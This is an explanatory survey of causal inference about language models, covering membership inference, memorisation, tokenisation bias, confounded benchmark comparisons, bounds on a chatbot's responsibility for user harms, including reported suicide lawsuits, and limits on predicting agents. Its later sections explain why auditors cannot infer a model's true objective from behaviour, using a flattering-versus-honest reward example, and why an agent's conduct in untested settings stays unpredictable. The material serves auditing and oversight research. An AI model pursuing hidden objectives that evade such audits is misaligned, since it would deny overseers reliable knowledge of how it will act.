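Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on research papers from February 2023 and used papers from February 2026 as non-members. Two versions of the method gave bounds of 1.37 and 1.39, close to the 1.49 obtained with comparable non-members. With heavily altered images, the better version gave 0.42 against a benchmark of 0.76, and the uncorrected figure was 1.51. These results are encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee under assumptions that can realistically be verified. They also recommend reporting the larger of the two bounds, which makes the reported bound more likely to be too high.

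### The order of training as a natural experiment

An evaluator who has copies of a model saved during training can avoid comparing old texts with new ones. Developers normally shuffle the training data, so a text's content doesn't affect when the model trains on it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a batch's average score after the model trains on it with the change for texts held out of training.

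Shuffling makes parallel trends more believable here than for offices that choose when to adopt AI. But Pythia's developers removed duplicates only from the training data, so it isn't exactly like the held-out data. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. If the model has already trained on a near-copy, this assumption fails and the estimate leaves out whatever the model learned from that copy.

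Lesci and colleagues scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. This gave each model a memorisation profile, a grid showing how much of each training batch the model retained at each later point. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Models forgot much of what they had memorised, and at the end of the first pass through the data they retained the most recent batches best. Profiles were similar across sizes, so the profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model well.

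These estimates are averages over groups of texts, so they can't show whether a model memorised a particular article. They also understate the immediate effect, because the developers saved Pythia only every 1,000 steps and a model may have forgotten part of a text by the next save. An earlier study by Pythia's developers found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suggest the results differ because the studies used different measures and statistical methods.

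Researchers can also deliberately vary when passages appear in training. *Hubble* (2025) trained six one-billion-parameter models, inserting test passages only during particular periods of training. This gives direct evidence on timing without assuming parallel trends, though only for the inserted passages. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of training data to test whether one model derives from another. A developer who kept a record of that order can check whether the behaviour of someone else's model reflects it.

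### A cutoff in the vocabulary

Another accident of training comes from the tokeniser, the program that divides text into the pieces a model processes. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. If the limit is 32,000, the 32,000th piece gets its own token and the 32,001st remains split into two tokens, although both pieces are about equally common.

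In Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, the treatment is having a token of one's own, and the outcome is the average log-probability the model gives to the string's characters. The method is called regression discontinuity. With k for a string's rank and K for the cutoff, the estimand is the jump in the average outcome at the cutoff:

lim(k→K from below) E[Y | k] − lim(k→K from above) E[Y | k]

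The key assumption, continuity, is that average outcomes would change smoothly with rank if there were no difference in treatment. If this holds, a sudden jump at the cutoff must come from the treatment.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside. The difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. This effect may add to the confounding in membership tests, since a name that became common only after the cutoff is unlikely to have its own token.

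The estimate applies only to strings near the cutoff, and very common words might respond differently. It is noisy if the analyst includes too few strings, and with many it relies on having the right curve on each side of the cutoff. Here it was unstable with fewer than 500 strings but stabilised with at least 1,000 on each side. Lesci and colleagues couldn't apply the method to existing open models, because developers rarely publish the strings that narrowly missed the vocabulary. They had to train new tokenisers and models, so the method avoids retraining only for someone who has those strings.

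### What an outsider can establish

Without the developer's help, researchers can sometimes estimate how much a model memorises documents of a certain kind. They need documents that are almost certainly in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and similar ones that are not. The credibility of the estimate depends on how much the two groups overlap and on the features used to compare them.

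Proving that a model trained on one particular text is harder. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a membership test can't do it, because a court would need to know the test's false positive rate, or how often models that had not trained on the text would produce the same result. Estimating that rate directly requires training such models, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do so.

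An author might instead compare how well a model predicts a published novel and an unpublished draft of it, which matches the novel in topic and style. This comparison can't show what the model would have done without training on the novel, because people review and quote published books. A model trained on the reviews but not the novel could still predict the published version better than the draft.

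Zhang and colleagues accept stronger evidence that a text was in a model's training data, such as the model reproducing a long and distinctive passage from it, which would be extremely unlikely otherwise. Reproducing a short or predictable passage doesn't justify the same conclusion. Failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data, since a model can train on a text without memorising it.

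An owner who plans ahead can run a small randomised experiment. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. The newspaper later compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to all billion possible numbers. If the model didn't train on the number, and nothing else about its training depended on the draw, every rank is equally likely apart from ties. The chance that the number ranks among the top 1,000 is then at most one in a million. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, but a positive result doesn't show whether the developer took the article from the newspaper's own site or from a copy elsewhere. Adding a number also comes too late for articles that developers have already collected.

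## Comparing existing models to infer what their training did

Many questions about training involve broad choices rather than particular texts. Examples are whether adding computer code to the data improves reasoning, and whether one company trains its models better than another. A developer can test these with controlled training runs, but outsiders usually have to compare finished models, which different companies built in different ways for their own reasons. Such comparisons are observational studies in which the unit is a model, the treatment is a choice its developer made, and the outcome is usually a benchmark score.

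### Thousands of models, few independent cases

Newer models tend to have more compute, more and different data, and better training methods, all at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to separate compute from methods by first comparing models of different sizes within a family, which share a training recipe. Even so, its estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction each year, depending on the family.

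Developers also tend to release the models that turn out well. Suppose a design choice lowers every model's score by 10 points, so that models that would have scored 40, 50, 60 and 70 score 30, 40, 50 and 60. If developers release only models that score at least 50, the released models average 60 without the choice and 55 with it. Comparing them would show a drop of 5 points, half the true effect.

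A large collection of models may also contain few independent ones, because many are fine-tuned from the same base model. All the descendants of one base share the choices made in its pre-training, just as all the pupils in a school get the same treatment in a trial that randomises by school. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 models, 200 from each of five bases, and the scores of models with the same base have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for cluster trials divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the 1,000 models are about as informative as ten unrelated ones. For a choice made in fine-tuning, shared ancestry is an advantage, because researchers can compare models with the same base and so hold pre-training constant.

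The usual remedy is to calculate standard errors that allow for clusters, but these are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that, with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, a test meant to give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. Linguists have the same problem with languages that share an ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes methods that handle it by modelling the family tree, but such methods can miss borrowing between branches, as *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) acknowledges of its own method. Similarly, an AI model trained on the answers of another company's model may resemble that model without descending from it.

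### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents a way to remove one important difference between models, how much they were trained on the test task, without knowing what was in their training data. For instance, a developer who adds multiple-choice questions to the training data will probably raise a model's score on a multiple-choice exam, even if none of the exam's questions leaked.

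They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices. To compare models with equal compute, they fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is compute, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. On MMLU it was 7.3 percentage points, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 19.1.

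They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and both gaps shrank to about half a point.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call test-task training a confounder because it differs between the groups and raises scores by itself. In their causal graph it is more exactly a mediator, a step through which a model's date affects its score. The adjustment formula can't be applied in either case, because nobody has recorded how much test-task training each model had. But researchers can still intervene on it by fine-tuning all the models. This is meant to carry out do(T = t), where T is the amount of test-task training, so that T no longer depends on when or by whom a model was trained and any remaining gap in scores must have another source.

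Fine-tuning can add practice but can't remove the practice a model already had. Suppose the first 100,000 examples raise a model's score by 10 points and later ones add nothing. If an old model has had no practice and a new one has already had 100,000 examples, fine-tuning both on another 100,000 removes the new model's advantage from practice. If later examples kept helping, the new model would still have an advantage. The method therefore assumes that the benefit of practice levels off and that the researchers gave each model enough practice to reach that point.

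Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, which then beat their original versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps were similar to those between old and new models, and they disappeared when both versions were given more practice. In the second, the researchers changed the format of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions were multiple-choice. Leaked questions would not easily explain why the advantage depended on the format.

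Models with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, and compute explained the MMLU scores better than before, so fine-tuning doesn't bring every model up to the same ceiling. It may still hide small differences. In a separate analysis, newer models' estimated advantage on GSM8K, excluding the effect of test-task training, was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a real improvement of about 6 points.

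The adjustment was less complete on five harder benchmarks, for which the researchers reused the same fine-tuning data.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead at equal compute | Size of the gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
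| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. The fine-tuning may have been unsuitable practice, since MMLU Pro offers ten answers per question and most of the fine-tuning questions offered four. Cutting MMLU Pro to four answers reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. But newer models may also really be better at these tasks.

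The study's newest models date from June 2024, so it can't show how much of the progress since then has the same explanation. The newer models' higher scores can still matter, because someone who uses a model without fine-tuning it benefits from any training it has had for the task. But someone choosing a model to fine-tune, or asking whether developers have become better at using compute, needs the adjusted comparison.

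### Predicting scores without explaining them

Many studies of finished models aim to predict scores, which requires weaker assumptions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Three numbers per model were enough to account for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They interpreted these as general ability, reasoning and programming. If S_m is the set of three numbers for model m, C_m its compute and E_m its error rate on some harder task, their model is

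S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ βᵀS_m + α

In the first equation, each model family f converts compute into capability at its own rate. The second equation uses the same β and α for every family, and σ⁻¹ maps an error rate between 0 and 1 to an unbounded scale. Because the second equation doesn't include compute, it works even for models whose developers don't disclose how much they used. Ruan and colleagues used it to accurately predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

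Such a forecast only needs the pattern among past models to continue. Ruan and colleagues make a causal claim when they describe programming ability as driving performance on agent tasks. Developers who train on a lot of code may also train on examples of using tools. Coding scores would then predict performance on agent tasks even if adding only code did nothing to improve it.

Even the three capabilities may partly reflect training on the test tasks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards (a Kendall's τ of 0.52 and 0.76). After fine-tuning, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The apparently separate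 capabilities may therefore largely reflect differences in how the models had been prepared for the benchmarks.

Later work makes the statistical models more detailed. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for further differences between model families and for correlations between benchmarks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides scores into contributions from compute, progress shared across the industry, the company and the individual model. In maths, it finds that models at the 90th percentile of model-specific efficiency used compute 186 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. It suggests that some developers may have targeted maths. If so, some of the apparent efficiency could come from test-task training, which a regression on compute, date and company can't separate from better methods.

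### Does instruction following come before maths?

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn from a leaderboard how capabilities affect each other. A strong base model may be good at both following instructions and maths, so the two could be correlated even if neither affects the other. They therefore treat the base model as a confounder and look for patterns among models fine-tuned from the same base.

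The method assumes that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. It also assumes that, within each base model, the capabilities affect one another linearly, in an order that is the same across base models, and that an independent random influence acts on each capability. If these influences don't follow a bell curve, independent component analysis can recover them from the scores. Which capabilities each influence affects then suggests the order. For example, if one influence affects both instruction following and maths, and another affects only maths, instruction following comes first.

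Jin and colleagues used more than 1,500 models derived from four base models, two Llama and two Qwen, to infer that general reasoning affects instruction following, which affects advanced maths. The data fitted this structure closely only after they left out a fifth base model, which fitted less well. They limit their causal conclusions to the other four.

Independence is the hardest assumption to believe. A careful team may use good instruction data and good maths data in the same fine-tuning run, and controlling for the base model doesn't remove the team's care as a common cause. Models that share a base may not be independent cases either, since Jin and colleagues note that the "base model" listed on the leaderboard is often itself a fine-tuned version of another model. The capability they call instruction following also mixes scores from IFEval, an instruction-following test, with scores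 from MATH, so its link with maths is hard to interpret.

The paper tested the link from instruction following to maths by fine-tuning models on IFEval's instructions, about 500 examples. The table shows scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
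| Gemma-2-9B (not one of the four) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Maths improved in the Qwen models but not in the other two. Jin and colleagues' graphs show a weaker link from instruction following to maths for Llama, with a weight of 0.27 for Llama-3-8B compared with 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B. But read literally, a weight of 0.27 implies that a 38-point gain in instruction following should add around 10 points in maths, and it added none. Jin and colleagues also point out that the Qwen gains may come from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

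The ordering also implies that training on maths alone should leave instruction following unchanged. The researchers couldn't test this, because fine-tuning on maths often damages other abilities. The link from general reasoning to instruction following is even less certain. In a 2025 blog post with the same title, they report that when they added two more base models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The ordering is best treated as a hypothesis about particular base models.

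### Regressions on design choices, and a check

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied how design choices relate to performance across 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024. They recorded each model's architecture and the make-up of its training data. When developers hadn't published the data, the researchers estimated its make-up by having the model generate thousands of texts with no prompt and sorting them by type. For models with known data, the share of web-like text in the generated sample had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share in the training data.

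Predicting benchmark scores from these features as well as model size and amount of data reduced errors by 3% to 28%. Models with more code in their training data did better at programming, but beyond about 20% to 25% code they did worse on language tasks. Models with more web text did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Few such studies check their associations by training models, but Liu and colleagues then trained models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results largely agreed with the regression, including the suggestion that 15% to 25% code balances programming and language ability. The result for web text was mixed, because one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%.

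The agreement makes the finding about code more credible, but the test covered only two findings, in models of one small size, after a tenth of the planned training. The models were also smaller than any that learned from the synthetic maths problems in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, so the test could have missed effects that appear only in larger models.

The training runs did not test architecture. For the architecture results, Liu and colleagues instead checked for a form of publication bias in which noisy results look large and attract attention. The corrected differences were small, such as 1.5 points for a popular way of encoding word positions. They acknowledge that this correction can't account for models that nobody released. Popular architectures also change over time along with many other things, so even a small difference may not be caused by the architecture.

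### What developers would have to disclose

To estimate the effect of a design choice from finished models, researchers would need to know everything that influenced both the choice and the benchmark score. At a minimum, developers would have to publish each model's compute, training dates, full data mixture and optimisation settings. They would also have to say which benchmarks guided their decisions, how much of the training data resembled those benchmarks, and which earlier models supplied parameters or training text. To account for selective release, they would have to report the runs they abandoned.

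Researchers with access to models' parameters can partly make up for undisclosed test-task training by fine-tuning every model themselves. They can't do this for models available only through a company's website, and fine-tuning can't equalise choices such as architecture.

Even full disclosure of training settings wouldn't guarantee overlap. If every developer adopted a new architecture in the same year that they all doubled their data, outsiders couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. Developers' internal experiments could help. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by training models on different ones and comparing benchmark scores. If developers published all of those runs, including the failures, outsiders would have models that differ in one known respect.

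## Individual harms and untested settings

Even when data can't determine an effect exactly, they may rule out many values for it. Partial identification means finding the range of values for an estimand that the data and the stated assumptions allow. It is useful for asking whether an AI system caused a particular person's harm and what a system will do in an untested setting, because the data seldom determine a single answer to either question.

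### How much a log shows by itself

James Robins and Charles Manski independently worked out what we can learn from data about a treatment's effect when we know nothing about why some people got it and others didn't (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014, *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*). To illustrate their method with the invented router log, suppose again that nobody recorded difficulty. The large model succeeded on 670 of its 1,000 queries, and the small model on 800 of its 1,000.

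The large model could have failed or succeeded on all of the small model's queries, so its success rate over all 2,000 queries is between 670/2,000 = 33.5% and 1,670/2,000 = 83.5%. By the same reasoning, the small model's rate is between 40% and 90%. The large model's advantage is therefore at least 33.5 − 90 = −56.5 points and at most 83.5 − 40 = 43.5 points.

For any yes-or-no outcome, with p for the share of units that got the treatment, the bounds are:

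lower = p E[Y | A = 1] − (1 − p) E[Y | A = 0] − p

upper = p E[Y | A = 1] − (1 − p) E[Y | A = 0] + (1 − p)

The upper and lower bounds always differ by p + (1 − p) = 1, or 100 percentage points. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But the range always includes zero, however large the log, because any set of outcomes could have occurred if the treatment had no effect on anyone. These "no-assumption" bounds still require a well-defined treatment and no interference.

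Further assumptions narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one narrows it, which shows readers what the conclusion depends on.

| Assumption | Large model's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −56.5 to 43.5 |
| The large model got queries that were at least as hard, on average | −13 to 43.5 |
| The large model never fails where the small one would succeed | 0 to 43.5 |
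| The large model got queries that were at least as hard, on average, within each recorded level of difficulty | 12.5 to 43.5 |
| No unmeasured confounding, given recorded difficulty | 12.5 |

If the large model's queries were harder, it would have scored at least 67% on the small model's queries, and the small model would have scored at most 80% on the large model's. The lower bound is therefore −13 points. If the log records difficulty, the same argument gives a lower bound of 20 points for hard queries and 5 for easy ones, or 12.5 overall. We can then conclude that the large model is better without assuming that the log records every confounder, as long as the large model's queries were still harder within each difficulty level.

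Masten, Poirier and Zhang (2024) connect these bounds with sensitivity analysis. As they gradually relax the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, the range widens until it reaches the no-assumption bounds.

### Would this person have come to harm anyway?

Whether a chatbot caused a particular user's harm is a counterfactual question. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) study the probability of necessity, which is the chance that someone who had the treatment and suffered the harm would have escaped it without the treatment:

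PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here Y = 1 means harm. Observational data alone put no limits on PN, and neither does a trial alone. Together they give a lower and an upper bound:

lower = max{0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1)}

upper = min{1, [P(Y(0) = 0) − P(A = 0, Y = 0)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1)}

In an invented population of 10,000 people, half use a chatbot. Some harm affects 200 users (4%) and 100 non-users (2%). A trial in the same population shows that 250 people (2.5%) would suffer the harm if nobody had access. Removing the chatbot makes no difference to the 100 non-users, so the other 150 must be users. Of the 200 users harmed with the chatbot, at least 50 would therefore have avoided the harm without it. The lower bound is 50/200 = 25%, or (0.03 − 0.025)/0.02 in the formula.

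The upper bound is 100% because the chatbot might have harmed 200 people who would otherwise have been fine and protected 150 others who would have been harmed without it. If we assume the chatbot never protects anyone, PN is exactly 25%. That assumption is reasonable for some poisons but doubtful for a chatbot, which might encourage one user to harm themselves and persuade another to seek help.

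A simple comparison of users and non-users suggests that the chatbot caused half of the harm among users, since (4% − 2%)/4% = 50%. This assumes that users would have had the non-users' rate of 2% without the chatbot, but the trial implies a rate of 3% (150 of 5,000). Because of confounding, the estimated share of the population that would suffer harm without the chatbot is wrong by only half a percentage point. PN is wrong by 25 percentage points because it divides that error by the 2% of the population who are harmed users.

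Confounding can also hide a treatment's responsibility for harm. In a contrived example from Tian and Pearl, half of patients choose a drug. Of these, 0.2% die, compared with 2.8% of those who avoid it, so the drug looks protective. In a trial, 1.6% die with the drug and 1.4% without it. People who avoided the drug and died make up 1.4% of the whole population, the same share that would have died if nobody had taken it. So none of the drug's users who died would have died without it, and PN is 100%. The trial alone would have suggested (1.6 − 1.4)/1.6 = 12.5%.

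More detailed data can raise the lower bound, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose the chatbot data include age. Of 2,500 users under 25, 120 suffered harm and 40 would have suffered it without the chatbot. For 2,500 older users, the numbers are 80 and 110. At least 80 of the 120 harmed young users, or 67%, would therefore have escaped harm without the chatbot, while the lower bound for older users is zero. Over all harmed users, the lower bound rises from 25% to 40%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by using even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure.

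### Incident reports and lawsuits

A perfect database of incidents would contain all 200 harmed users in the example, but it would not show whether the chatbot caused 200 of those harms, 50 or none, because it would not show how many of those users would have been harmed without the chatbot. It would also omit anyone the chatbot protected. Incident reports can show that a kind of harm occurs among users and suggest how it happens, but not how much of it the system caused.

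Civil courts commonly ask whether something is more probable than not, which corresponds to a PN above 50%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as a criterion for responsibility. Without confounding, this is a cautious rule, because

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users. If RR is above 2, PN must be above 50%. A smaller RR doesn't clear the company, because the formula gives only a lower bound. In the invented example, RR is exactly 2, but the true range for PN is 25% to 100%. These statistics would not settle the case for either side.

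Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) count at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies by the end of 2025. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, the negligence and wrongful-death claims in several cases, including *Raine*, a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, will probably depend on causation and on the facts of each case. Some cases may never produce a ruling on causation, since Calvert (2026) reports in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that settlements appeared likely in several suits against Character Technologies.

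Legal responsibility also depends on more than PN. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A court could accept both arguments even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT.

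The rate of harm if nobody had access to chatbots is the hardest number to obtain. The four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT had no group without a chatbot, and the most serious harms are too rare for a trial of that size to measure. If a harm affects 10 in 100,000 people without a chatbot and 12 in 100,000 with one, a trial would need more than 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A national ban like Italy's applies to a whole population, but it removes access only briefly and incompletely.

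Courts have evidence that population studies lack, such as the conversation itself and the person's medical history. This evidence can make a causal story much more or less believable. In statistical terms, it places the person in a much narrower group than "users under 25", and PN for that group could be very different from PN for all users under 25. But the narrower the group, the less likely it is that anyone has measured how often its members come to harm without a chatbot.

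### What an agent will do somewhere new

Developers have a similar problem when predicting how an AI agent will behave in an untested setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from the agent's past behaviour. In their basic setup, the observer has seen the agent's inputs, decisions and the results, including how well each result served the agent's goal.

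They assume the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of equations for what causes what, and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities the model implies, which need not correspond to anything inside the actual system. They call the agent grounded if these beliefs are correct about the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer watched it.

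In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. During training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. In these patients, B always works and A works half the time. In the rest, each treatment works a third of the time. The developer wants to use the AI for people who take another drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure.

The observer has never seen how the other 60% of patients respond when their blood pressure is healthy, so the AI's model could imply anything about them, even though B looks like the better choice. According to that model, B's success rate is between 40% and 100% and A's is between 20% and 80%, so B's advantage is between −40 and 80 points. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree with every observation. In one, the success rate is 80% for B and 20% for A, so an AI with that model would choose B. In the other, it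 is 40% for B and 80% for A, so the AI would choose A.

An observer can rule out a decision d* if its best case is worse than the worst case of some other decision d. If the new setting fixes a variable at z and the agent sees no further information, the condition is

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

where the subscripts show which decision the agent took, and P(z) is how often z occurred in training. Suppose healthy blood pressure had occurred in 90% of training patients, with the same success rates among them. B would then work for at least 90% of patients and A for at most 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%, so the observer could rule out A. With these success rates, healthy blood pressure must occur in more than two thirds of training patients for the prediction to be certain.

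The table shows how the bounds in the original example, where 40% are healthy, depend on what the observer knows. Predicting the AI's choice requires one of the lower bounds to be above zero.

| What the observer knows | Lower bound on B's advantage | Lower bound on A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and everyone will have healthy blood pressure | −40 points | −80 points |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs are only approximately correct | −55 | −88 |
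| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good | −64 | −82 |
| The AI is grounded, and 90% of patients in the new population will have healthy blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −55 | −100 |
| The AI is grounded, and blood pressure will change in some unspecified way | −100 | −100 |

In the last case, past behaviour rules out nothing, however much of it the observer has seen.

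Knowing more about the agent's world model can narrow the range. Suppose we knew that nothing in the AI's model affects both blood pressure and the outcome. The AI would then expect patients whose blood pressure improves with the new drug to respond like those who already had healthy blood pressure. It would expect B to work for all of them and A for half, so it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under the weaker assumption that a measured variable accounts for any such common causes. Observing a grounded agent in several settings helps too, especially if each one fixes some of the variables that the new setting will fix.

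Some questions about an agent's beliefs cannot be answered even with perfect observation. One is whether, according to the agent's model, a decision would have served a person equally well if they had been of another race or gender. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds on the difference between the two cases are always one unit wide and include zero, like the no-assumption bounds.

These are mathematical results with small invented examples. They assume agents that maximise expected utility, exactly or approximately, and it isn't clear how well that describes current language models. An agent with less consistent behaviour would probably be harder to predict, so the bounds may be optimistic.

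### Different objectives, identical outputs

In most of these examples, the observer can measure what the agent is pursuing. An observer who can't might try inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function, or scoring rule, that would explain the observed behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies the method to language models, notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

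Some of the differences between these functions are harmless. For an agent that favours higher-reward actions but chooses with some randomness, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential" Φ, which can be any function of the current state. The reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s produces the same behaviour as

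r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′) | s, a]

where s′ is the next state and β is the weight on future rewards. When a chatbot gives a single reply, this amounts to adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a flattering one is then equivalent to a reward of 6 and 5.

Other differences between reward functions matter when the setting changes. Suppose a coding agent can finish a task alone, for a reward of 1.5, or ask the user for help. One reward function gives 1 for asking. Another gives 2 if the user replies and 0 otherwise, and half of users reply. Asking is worth 1 on average under both, so the agent works alone either way. If it moves to a company where everyone replies, asking is worth 2 under the second function, and an agent with that function starts asking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*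 (2022) proves that behaviour in the original setting can't distinguish reward functions that differ in this way, because they only redistribute reward among the possible next states.

Researchers who infer language models' objectives handle this ambiguity in different ways. *IR³* (2026) trains a reward function to distinguish a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, and acknowledges that other functions could produce the same fine-tuned model. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) calculates a probability distribution over reward functions, so a wide distribution shows that many remain possible. A distribution is more informative than a single guess, but if two functions predict exactly the same outputs, their relative probability depends entirely on the auditor's initial assumptions, and no amount of data can change it.

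*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that finding the true reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same result in a given application. That is good enough for reproducing an agent's behaviour where it already works. But an auditor usually wants to know what the agent will do in conditions that haven't occurred yet, where the plausible functions may predict different behaviour.

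### Deciding with a wide range

A range of possible effects can be enough to make a decision, even when the exact effect is unknown. In the router log, the large model can't be more than 43.5 points better than the small one, whatever confounding there was. If the large model costs so much that only a 50-point advantage would justify it, the company can reject it without further assumptions. Likewise, a developer worried about one dangerous action needs to know only that the agent will prefer some other action, not which one.

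But many decisions depend on whether an effect is positive or negative, and no-assumption bounds can never show which it is. Even if we assume that the large model got harder queries, its advantage could be anywhere from −13 to 43.5 points. Reasonable people can disagree about what to do with such a range because they may weigh the possible mistakes differently.

One approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best choice. The company could lose up to 13 points if it sends every query to the large model and up to 43.5 if it sends every query to the small one, so the large model is the better choice by this rule. Splitting the queries is better still, as *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows for this kind of problem. If the company sends 77% of queries to the large model, the largest possible regret is 13 × 43.5 / (13 + 43.5),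 or about 10 points.

*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) describes a more cautious rule for healthcare, which is to keep the standard treatment unless the lower bound on the new treatment's benefit is above zero. Under this rule, the company should keep the small model if it is the current standard. The two rules then lead to opposite decisions from the same data and assumptions, and the paper concludes that there is no universal definition of the best decision.

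If the company randomly assigns each query to one of the models, it will also be running a trial, and the range will soon shrink. A family in court can't run a trial, because the person they lost can't live through those months again without the chatbot.
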